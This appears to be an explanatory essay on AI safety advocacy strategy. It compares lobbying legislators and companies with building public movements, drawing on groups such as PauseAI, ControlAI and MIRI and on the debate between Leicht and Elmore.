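# Public Campaigning and Institutional Lobbying for AI Safety: Which Works, and How to Combine Them

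## What bottom-up and top-down campaigning mean in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, unintended failures or loss of human control. Much of the work is technical research. The rest is political work to get governments and AI companies to accept safeguards, which range from published safety procedures to a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks.

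A top-down, or institutional, campaign for AI safety tries to persuade decision-makers, such as legislators, officials and the heads of AI companies. A bottom-up, or public, campaign informs or organises ordinary people so that decision-makers respond to them. Some campaigners would start with institutions, some would start with the public, and others think each approach needs the other.

### Audience, method and demand

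"Top-down" and "bottom-up" refer only to a campaign's audience, not its method. Campaigners divide methods into an inside game, which works through a system's accepted channels, and an outside game, which puts pressure on the system from outside. *AI safety advocacy*, 80,000 Hours' guide to advocacy as a career, describes most movements as a balance of the two.

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up campaigning is separate from the one between inside and outside methods, although the two often overlap. Meetings with legislators are usually both top-down and inside, and marches are usually both bottom-up and outside. In September 2025, however, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he directed his appeal to the firm's management,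 directors and employees. This was top-down campaigning, because he was addressing deciders, but his method was well outside the accepted channels. Television advertising is the opposite case, since it reaches the public by a conventional route.

The size of the demand is a third, separate distinction. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents to the government. These demands are modest by the field's standards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, goes much further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would ban superintelligence and halt work on any system whose training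 takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Some reckless breaches could bring 20 years in prison.

Campaigners can make large requests in quiet meetings as well as in street protests. The clearest example is ControlAI, a nonprofit that works in Britain and the United States. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, notes that the group organises no demonstrations and relies more on lobbying. In its briefings with members of Congress, ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It declines to support measures that do not reduce the risk of human extinction, and gives moratoriums on data centres as an example.

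ControlAI also helps citizens send messages to their representatives. Lobbyists call this grassroots lobbying, in which a campaigner asks the public to appeal to legislators. In direct lobbying, the campaigner asks legislators to take a position on a bill. "Top-down" therefore describes ControlAI's main strategy but not everything it does.

### How each strategy is supposed to produce a law

The top-down chain of cause and effect runs:

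*briefing → understanding → position → bill → law*

In top-down campaigning, a campaigner briefs a legislator or an aide. The legislator comes to understand the risk, takes a public position on it, and then sponsors or backs a bill, which the legislature passes. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* covers the early stages in two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and convince them to take a stance. These people include civil servants, journalists and civil society groups as well as lawmakers. ControlAI believes that clear and honest explanation will bring a legislator from a first briefing to a public position, without elaborate political manoeuvring. Because any country could build superintelligence, ControlAI treats national laws as a step towards an international treaty.

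The usual doubt about this chain is whether legislators' positions will become law. Signing a statement commits a legislator to little, whereas a bill has to get through committees, industry opposition and a vote, and often needs an executive's signature. According to 80,000 Hours, there are sometimes a dozen chances to kill a bill. In Britain, ControlAI's outreach had got as far as an amendment that the House of Commons had not yet considered when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* appeared. In Washington, both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee in November 2026. Two months in committee does not prove that the bill has failed, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds from the day it was unveiled, in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules.

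A win may also not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set up a transparency regime for developers. President Trump later rescinded the order.

The bottom-up chain is different at the start:

*education → concern → salience → pressure → law*

People learn about the risk and start to worry about it. The issue then has to become more salient, which means it has more influence on how people vote and act, as distinct from what they think of it. Salience leads to mobilisation, in which people express their opinion through calls, votes, petitions and protests. Legislators pass a law in response to this pressure.

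PauseAI's *Theory of Change* follows roughly this order. PauseAI, a volunteer network that wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, plans to grow its membership and use protests to raise awareness and recruit. Alongside this public campaign, it plans to lobby decision-makers directly. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop, so its lobbying targets include those firms and the governments with leverage over them.

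The doubt here is whether public concern turns into pressure. Concern is already common. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed the public in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. That figure doesn't show whether respondents would raise the issue unprompted or change their vote over it. Transformer, which reports the survey, describes turning that wariness into action as a challenge.

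Campaigners see the same gap. *One year of PauseAI UK* defines the British branch's task as turning diffuse public concern into a focused political force and sustaining the pressure long enough to matter. *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) introduces a newer American group whose stated aim is to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Because this goal is about salience, a group can miss it even if every poll shows public agreement.

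Much of the case for combining the two strategies comes from their overlap before the last step they share. A legislator who feels public pressure still has to take a position and find a drafted text to support. PauseAI UK argues that only deep public buy-in can overcome industry lobbying, which is one of the forces that stop bills on the top-down route.

### How the field came to have both

Until 2023, experts did most of the campaigning. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) found that researchers and engineers used open letters, conferences, statements of principle and private talks with officials between 2013 and 2019. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers endorsed.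 In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew it. A few efforts, such as the viral videos of the campaign against autonomous weapons, sought a wide audience. But the campaigners' authority still came from their expertise and, at Google, from the difficulty of replacing them.

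Belfield also explained why this had worked, drawing on research into expert communities. According to the paper, such groups persuade when the issue is uncertain and salient, the experts have access to decision-makers, good data exist, the decision is at an early or technical stage, and the experts are credible and more united than their opponents. Several of these conditions fade with time. Belfield expected that the experts' opportunity to influence decisions might shrink as the terms of the debate settled and the subject became more political.

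AI safety became a political issue soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

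Two months after the letter, in May 2023, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later the group was coordinating protests in thirteen countries. Stop AI followed in 2024. By PauseAI's account, Stop AI's two founders left PauseAI because it would not let them take illegal direct action, such as blocking the doors of an office.

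Expert work continued and had its largest successes in these same years, including Biden's order, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act. The argument for going to the public later grew stronger, first when Biden's order was revoked and then when investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in August 2025. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs set up to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who do not. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

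Public campaigning grew quickly from then on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories from across American politics. In March 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, which Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) presents as a way to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. The institute also brought labour unions, churches and conservative broadcasters together behind a joint declaration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that these new allies may not share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

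Street protests broadened in the same way. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. By November 2026 the campaign Stop The AI Race was announcing rallies in about 20 cities ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), though the recent marches in London and San Francisco drew hundreds of people at most.

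### The main organisations

Of the groups in the table, Humans First has changed most. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces it to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that incubated it and lent it money. It launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right wing, then became purely conservative in April under Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party organiser. It has since begun opposing data centres, a cause that ControlAI declines to support. Its website now uses the phrase "conservative social movement", which Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) quotes and disputes.

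The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an older research organization. Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Organisation | Main audience | Main demand | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (2023) | The public; also governments and chip firms | A pause on frontier AI until developers can prove it safe, under democratic control | Calls itself a global grassroots movement |
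| Stop AI (2024) | AI companies, through civil disobedience | An end to the race to human-level AI | The most radical of the groups, according to Transformer |
| ControlAI (2023) | Lawmakers; also their constituents | A global ban on superintelligence | Calls itself a nonprofit working to reduce AI's risks to humanity |
| Encode | State and federal lawmakers | Specific laws, such as SB 53 | A youth-led advocacy group, according to 80,000 Hours |
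| MIRI | Governments; also the reading public | An international agreement on the pattern of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | A research institute, according to zougla.gr |
| Future of Life Institute (2014) | The public and policymakers | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Calls itself the oldest and largest AI think tank |
| Humans First (2026) | Conservative voters; also lawmakers | A stop to new data centres; ordinary people's control over AI | Calls itself a conservative social movement |

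### Where the positions part

The disagreement about strategy rests on four factual disputes. The earliest in the top-down chain is whether contact with lawmakers influences them at all. ControlAI cites the share of parliamentarians it briefed who went on to support its campaign. A sceptic can reply that legislators who accept such a meeting may already be partly persuaded, and that signing a statement does not commit them to voting for legislation.

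Campaigners disagree about whether educating the public changes what people believe, and whether it leaves them with an accurate picture. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI and social movements for the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that many technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to follow complex topics. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance with the wider anti-AI movement to attract many passionate people who misunderstand the problem.

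Even if public education makes people more concerned about AI, that concern may not turn into political pressure, since a voter can favour strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate based on housing prices.

The last dispute is whether each strategy harms the other. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would muddy the policy debate and lead people to associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Rogers accepts that a radical wing can tarnish a whole cause, especially through violence, but argues that it can also help moderate groups by raising the issue's profile. Critics of the inside game worry about the opposite harm, that companies will use their safety researchers as evidence of good conduct while continuing to build more powerful systems at full speed.

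## The case for persuading institutions first

Very few people make the decisions that AI safety campaigners care about, and campaigners can usually identify them. When OpenAI set out to convert from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, much depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both investigated the plan. The advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology briefed both attorneys general's offices on what was at stake. According to 80,000 Hours, the attorneys general eventually required several legal controls and safeguards. The two groups relied on briefings, a coalition letter and a court filing, none of which needed a mass following. Nobody can be sure how much their work contributed, and 80,000 Hours concedes that advocacy in general has this problem.

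Congress is larger, but its staff have little time for AI. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025. He estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he is roughly right, one good meeting could supply much of what an office knows about AI, but a bad one could lead the office to stop meeting with other groups.

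AI companies also lobby lawmakers directly. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. If safety groups don't lobby legislators too, legislators will hear mainly from the industry.

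### Why the technical detail matters

Useful AI rules are technical and go out of date. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applied the idea to European AI law. A worked example comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose profile there lists previous work in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU.

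*A Moving Target* (Leicht, 2025) traces the drafting of the EU's AI Act. The Act began as rules for finished AI systems in use. After powerful general-purpose models arrived, drafters added a late provision with thresholds for training compute (the number of computing operations used to train a model) and duties that applied before release. Developers then began to improve results by letting models compute for longer when answering, and they began to release models in small steps. The provision fitted these changes badly, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a Code of Practice.

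The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recommends that regulators gather evidence and adjust their rules continuously instead of writing them once. Rules revised this often depend on the people who revise them. One demand that follows from this view comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI body, at least $84 million a year. A lobbyist can take that figure to a budget aide, but it would be hard to organise a march around it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

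Some people in AI safety also fear that campaigning would damage the careful reasoning that the field's reputation depends on. A commenter on *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* considers this a real drawback, but suspects that much of the field's distaste for advocacy is just bias.

### Leicht's argument from changing demands

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the fullest argument against a popular movement. He argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge its progress by the demand. This makes demands hard to change, because a new one can look like betrayal and a debate about it can split the group. But AI safety needs demands that change, because nobody yet knows which policies will work in the end, and the answer shifts with the strength of Chinese models and with how developers divide their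 computing power between training and use.

One of his examples is a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. People did propose this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants in an early debate about pausing broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4. By 2025 several companies had released systems well beyond that level, so a movement still making that demand would have been asking governments to undo two years of products.

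Leicht's other example is a legal threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Regulators chose such thresholds to identify the most capable models, but the count is a weaker guide to capability when models improve through further training after the main run or through computation at the time of use. Leicht concludes that a movement built around either demand would be unworkable today.

The Sanders–Casar bill still uses the 10²⁵ figure, so the figure has lasted longer than his argument would suggest. This supports Leicht's view that campaigns keep old numbers, but members of Congress introduced the bill, so legislators can be slow to update too. The flaw also matters less for a ban than for ordinary regulation, because a regulator who wants to single out the few most dangerous systems needs an accurate measure, while someone who wants to stop all frontier work may not mind a threshold that covers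 too much.

Leicht's other objection is that AI safety has no visible victories. Road safety campaigners could count deaths. If seat belt laws reduced deaths but not by enough, supporters could see why the campaign should move on to car design or speed limits. But nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction. Some apparent victories may even make matters worse, for instance if companies stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. He thinks the measures that safety groups can agree on, such as whistleblower protection, are too modest to rally a crowd.

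He expects such a movement to drift towards its members' other concerns, and warns about astroturfing and extreme protesters. He also argues that a legislator who hears only that the public wants AI regulation can satisfy that demand with a law that does little about the dangers. This gets easier as the connection between supporters' demands and experts' proposals gets looser.

### How far Elmore's reply answers him

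Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2023, when critics were already complaining that pause campaigners' demands were neither specific nor realistic. She replied that advocates do not write laws, and that no campaigner controls the final text because American legislatures debate and amend every bill. She saw the public's role as supplying the purpose of a law, which she called its spirit, while legislators and specialists work out the wording. Elmore defined a pause as a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it is safe to proceed. She preferred this message because it is short and puts the burden of proof on companies.

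This answers much of Leicht's argument about changing demands. Elmore's definition sets no numerical threshold that the technology could pass, and a movement that asks companies to prove safety can keep asking however they train their models. The campaign Stop The AI Race has gone further by asking the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to a pause if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched with the group in San Francisco, says he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. He joined because this demand was clear and somebody could conceivably meet it. Winning such a commitment would also be a visible victory, since anyone can check whether a chief executive has made it.

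Elmore's reply works less well against the point about incentives. If legislators choose the wording, they can choose wording that sounds like a pause but leaves the danger in place, and somebody with technical knowledge has to notice and object. In her own essay, Elmore gives the example of a government that caps computing power while algorithms keep improving. The next large training run after the cap could then bring a sudden jump in ability, so she suggested that regulators might need to allow scheduled, controlled increases in compute. Whether a pause reduces the risk therefore depends on details that her division of labour leaves to other people. This is a reason for specialists to work alongside a movement, as Elmore wants, rather than a reason to avoid having one.

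Leicht returned to the question in March 2026 with the essay *Press Play To Continue*, which attacked a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction. The critique *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises his fear as a "second best" pause, in which Congress would stop American development alone, without the export controls that a safety advocate would want. A reader commenting on the critique pointed out that the bill already banned exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections.

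Leicht's alternative would begin with transparency, continue with outside auditing and then add narrow interventions for whatever danger remained. The critique's harder question is what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. Leicht's answer in the comments did not address this. He agreed that an anti-AI movement would form whatever safety advocates did, but doubted that they could steer it precisely enough to get a useful policy. He thought they might have just enough influence to discredit their own position.

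Institutional campaigners also have trouble deciding what to demand. Leicht admitted in *A Moving Target* that he could not tell the US government which comprehensive AI policy to adopt. He also thought it bad politics to describe an enormous danger and offer a minor remedy, because legislators who take up an issue want a solution to go with it. Lobbyists therefore still need something to propose, though they can change their request more easily than a movement can.

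### Narrow groups instead of a broad movement

Leicht still wants to involve the public, through several organisations each representing a real constituency on the part of AI that affects it. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. He suggests that workers could organise around jobs and artists around copyright. Such groups are harder for outsiders to take over because their members joined for one concrete issue. Their mistakes would also do less harm to safety researchers, because few people would think of them as AI safety groups.

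Leicht's own point about incentives reveals a weakness in the plan. An artists' group can promise a legislator its members' gratitude for a copyright law, but not as easily for a law on loss of control, which its members may never have discussed. Encode has backed both child protection measures and California's SB 53, but this does not show that a union or an artists' guild would do the same.

### The dispute over research and lobbying

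People who favour institutions also disagree about how to spend their money. In 2025 Green-Lowe used public websites and LinkedIn to count the staff of organisations working on American AI governance. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Some researchers also brief officials. When he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time doing this, half as effectively as professionals, the ratio was still almost three to one.

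Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. A surveyor is a good investment for a construction crew of 1,000, because the surveyor's work makes everyone more productive, but in a crew of two, the surveyor should help build instead. AI policy research likewise does most of its good by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. He believes the main obstacle is the companies' incentives, which experts already understand well enough, and that the remaining task is the political work of changing them.

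His count is approximate. He relied on job titles, kept the underlying list private, and led a lobbying group that most of the field's large funders had declined to fund. But his broad conclusion has support elsewhere. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. It also quotes an expert who would rather see a newcomer meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages.

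The case for research is partly that it is less risky than lobbying. A useless paper wastes its author's time, whereas bad lobbying can entrench a poor law or turn one party against the whole subject. Leicht's uncertainty about which policies work is another reason to keep studying them. Green-Lowe replied that some measures would help under almost any assumptions. He would require a company to get a second opinion, from someone such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before it deploys a billion-dollar model. The two men disagree about how much a government needs to know before it acts.

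The Center for AI Policy tested the lobbying side of this argument. Its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years and drafted a licensing law for advanced AI. In three cases, congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The group closed when its money ran out. A former employee who wrote about the closure blamed rushed hiring, which put people in unsuitable jobs, and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy. According to the same account, less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and nobody really knew what the group's work had achieved. Two years is short for a lobbying campaign, so this is weak evidence against lobbying, but the group's record gives donors little reason to fund meetings rather than papers.

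### What happened to the gains

Biden's executive order, the insiders' best-known American success, lasted less than fifteen months. It required developers to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. As Green-Lowe pointed out, a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. Trump could revoke the order without asking Congress because Congress had never voted on it. *We're Not Ready* had raised the same problem with a pause, saying that one imposed by executive order would be bad if the next party in power was likely to overturn it and enforcement was patchy.

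Green-Lowe blamed the campaigners as well as Trump. He argued that they should have insisted on public support from both parties, and that the Republican aides he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. A defender of the order told him that many people had expected Congress to do nothing, which made executive action attractive if time was short. The order had also drawn attention to safety testing at the labs. Both views may be right, since the order could have been the best measure available and still have been easy to revoke.

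Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted better. According to Transformer, it hired technical experts from leading labs to evaluate new models, and other countries set up similar bodies. Campaigners gained a source of expertise inside government, but the institute studies AI systems and does not regulate them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that the British AI bill has stalled, even though 89% of people in Britain want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers.

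The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a statute, so no single official can cancel it. Transformer credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with its requirements on transparency and red-teaming. EU lawmakers have since delayed and cut back important provisions. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, not the general-purpose models that worry safety campaigners most. The Act has proved harder to undo than Biden's order, but legislatures can still postpone safeguards they have passed.

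PauseAI thinks insider gains are weak because no voters reward a politician for following a briefing. At a conference the group held at the European Parliament, an MEP told its campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. One politician's remark is not enough to establish PauseAI's explanation, and she may have been looking for a polite way to decline. Still, a briefing cannot supply the public support she said she needed.

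### Pressure from inside the companies

Employees can also pressure their own companies, as Google staff did when they opposed Project Maven, but that victory has not lasted. 80,000 Hours notes that Google recently agreed to let the US government use its AI models for "all lawful purposes".

In the largest recent effort, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early copy of the list had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

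Unlike the Google protest, this statement had support from management. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording and he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The companies reasoned that slowing down alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage, and the statement committed them to nothing in the meantime. It therefore shows that concern had reached the top of the industry, but it is little evidence of whether employees can make a reluctant employer change course.

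The idea spread quickly among policymakers and company leaders. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take it up in their September talks. CBS News reported later that month that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to the news agency ANI, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

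On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Outside auditing is the second stage of Leicht's programme, and an administration hostile to regulation had endorsed it. It is unclear how much credit safety campaigners deserve, because the companies had been asking for something similar. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as legally unenforceable. If an auditor found a system too dangerous to release, the accord would not give any court the power to block the release.

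## The case for building public support first

Campaigners who want to build public support first believe that safeguards on AI will stay voluntary, or easy to revoke, until enough voters want something stronger. Holly Elmore made this case in a 2023 essay for an online debate about pausing AI. She had come from animal advocacy and thought AI safety was using only half of other movements' tactics.

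### Elmore's argument for public advocacy

Elmore traced this neglect to the time before ChatGPT, when AI risk lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming absurd. Private work with companies and officials was then the only approach that had a chance, and it suited a field full of technical people. Elmore thought the field kept working this way after the public had become willing to listen. In August 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence. Support for a pause was lower, at 51% to 61% depending on the pollster and the wording.

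Elmore's main claim is that voters help politicians stand up to industry. A legislator who can point to worried constituents has less need to weaken a bill to pass it. She also expected public pressure to help people working directly with AI companies. At the time, ARC, a research group, depended on the companies' goodwill to evaluate their models. Elmore thought companies facing a suspicious public might start asking for such evaluations themselves.

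Google DeepMind did not let Britain's AI Security Institute examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a protest letter signed by more than 60 politicians. A couple of months later, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. The timing fits Elmore's prediction, though it doesn't establish that the letter changed Google's mind.

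Elmore chose a pause as her demand partly because it shifts the burden of proof. Companies may currently build a system until somebody shows that it is too dangerous, whereas under a pause they would first have to show that it was safe. She thought the demand would be useful even if it failed, because licensing and monitoring would look moderate by comparison. She also valued the delay itself. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and a comparable requirement for AI would delay development by years when some experts expected catastrophe within five. The delay would help only if people used it to make AI safer and if other countries did not continue development, which is why she wanted the pause to be global.

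Elmore's last argument was that the public will hear about AI whether or not safety campaigners speak, and if they stay silent, it will hear from the industry and from politicians with their own purposes. By April 2026 the pro-industry network Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Elmore conceded that publicity could turn a pause into one party's slogan, but she expected AI to become partisan anyway.

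### Her spectrum of inside and outside tactics

To explain what was missing, Elmore arranged the tactics of animal advocates on a spectrum from inside to outside. The Good Food Institute is near the inside end, and it welcomed an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a company developing alternatives to conventional meat. Other groups negotiate welfare commitments with companies or put welfare laws such as California's Proposition 12 to a popular vote. The Humane League also negotiates with companies, but it holds protests and has targeted Tyson in social media campaigns. Near the outside end, activists from Direct Action Everywhere break into factory farms at night, take some animals away and film the conditions.

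Elmore argued that these groups depend on each other. A meat company is more willing to sign a welfare commitment when refusing would bring protesters or a damaging film. Several people in AI safety had told her they wanted "a Humane League for AI" as a better alternative to public campaigning. She replied that the Humane League itself campaigns in public and benefits from the presence of more radical groups.

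On her matching spectrum for AI safety, almost everything the field considered acceptable fell on the inside half. She added that outside tactics are often easier for the public to understand. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone, and then learns that the speaker works for an AI company, may decide the warning is insincere.

The comparison is limited because a meat company can treat animals somewhat better and go on selling meat, while a leading AI company that paused would be giving up its most important work as its rivals continued. The kind of pressure that wins welfare commitments therefore seems more likely to secure early access for evaluators than to bring about a pause. Animal advocates also disagree about whether radical groups help moderate ones.

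### Giving people a say in the risk

The democratic argument for going to the public is that if a few companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives, the people who bear it should have a say in whether the companies go ahead. This argument does not depend on whether public pressure works. One of the principles listed at Keep the Future Human is that decisions about AI's role in transforming society "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". In autumn 2026, activists from Pull The Plug made a similar point more bluntly when they interrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking and shouted that they had not consented to what the company was planning to build.

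Transformer reports that the group Pull The Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. In these assemblies, ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts and then vote on recommendations. Supporters of institutional campaigning can argue that voters already have a say through the legislators whom lobbyists brief, but Pull The Plug thinks this is inadequate because ministers listen to the industry.

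New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They considered more than 50 proposals, on matters such as bias, accuracy and the environmental impact of data centres, and approved 35 with strong consensus. This is good evidence that ordinary people can work through a technical subject and agree. But the county had asked for advice on its own services. Companies racing to train more powerful models have not asked for the public's advice, and earlier movements that demanded citizens' assemblies rarely had much success.

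The democratic argument also does not establish what people would choose. A well-informed public might accept considerable risk in return for new medicines or faster growth, so anyone who wants a pause to prevent extinction needs a further reason to think the public would vote for one. A vote in one country would not represent people elsewhere who face the same danger.

### The argument from candour

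In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that campaigners who soften their message mislead the people they are trying to persuade. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied by describing much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

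Soares believes that listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment and become suspicious when the proposed remedy is much smaller than the supposed danger. His example is SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, because a slightly less controversial bill might have survived. Soares instead noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. In his view, they had never understood that the bill's supporters feared for everyone's lives, and a bill that asked for little more than annual safety reports gave them no reason to think so. He somewhat understates the bill, which also provided for outside audits and a way to shut a model down in an emergency.

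Soares admits that the veto fits both readings, so he looks for better evidence in the responses to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which states the danger without hedging. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that frankness might have failed in 2023 even though it worked in 2025. The sample is small, and Soares also reports less encouraging results. Famous people whom he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly.

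Leahy and Gabe had earlier made a much harsher charge, that many people in AI safety were lying for personal gain. They wrote that these people privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly praised "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable, because they wanted to keep their influence with companies and politicians. Leahy and Gabe argued that, as a result, politicians saw a halt as a fringe position and companies could present their own policies as the sensible middle ground.

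One reader objected that a person can honestly support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and they deceive nobody unless they hide their preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations believed in a halt at all, since secret dishonesty is hard to distinguish from plain disagreement. These replies answer the charge of lying, but they do less to address the practical complaint that a legislator who hears only the second-best request cannot know that the speaker thinks it inadequate.

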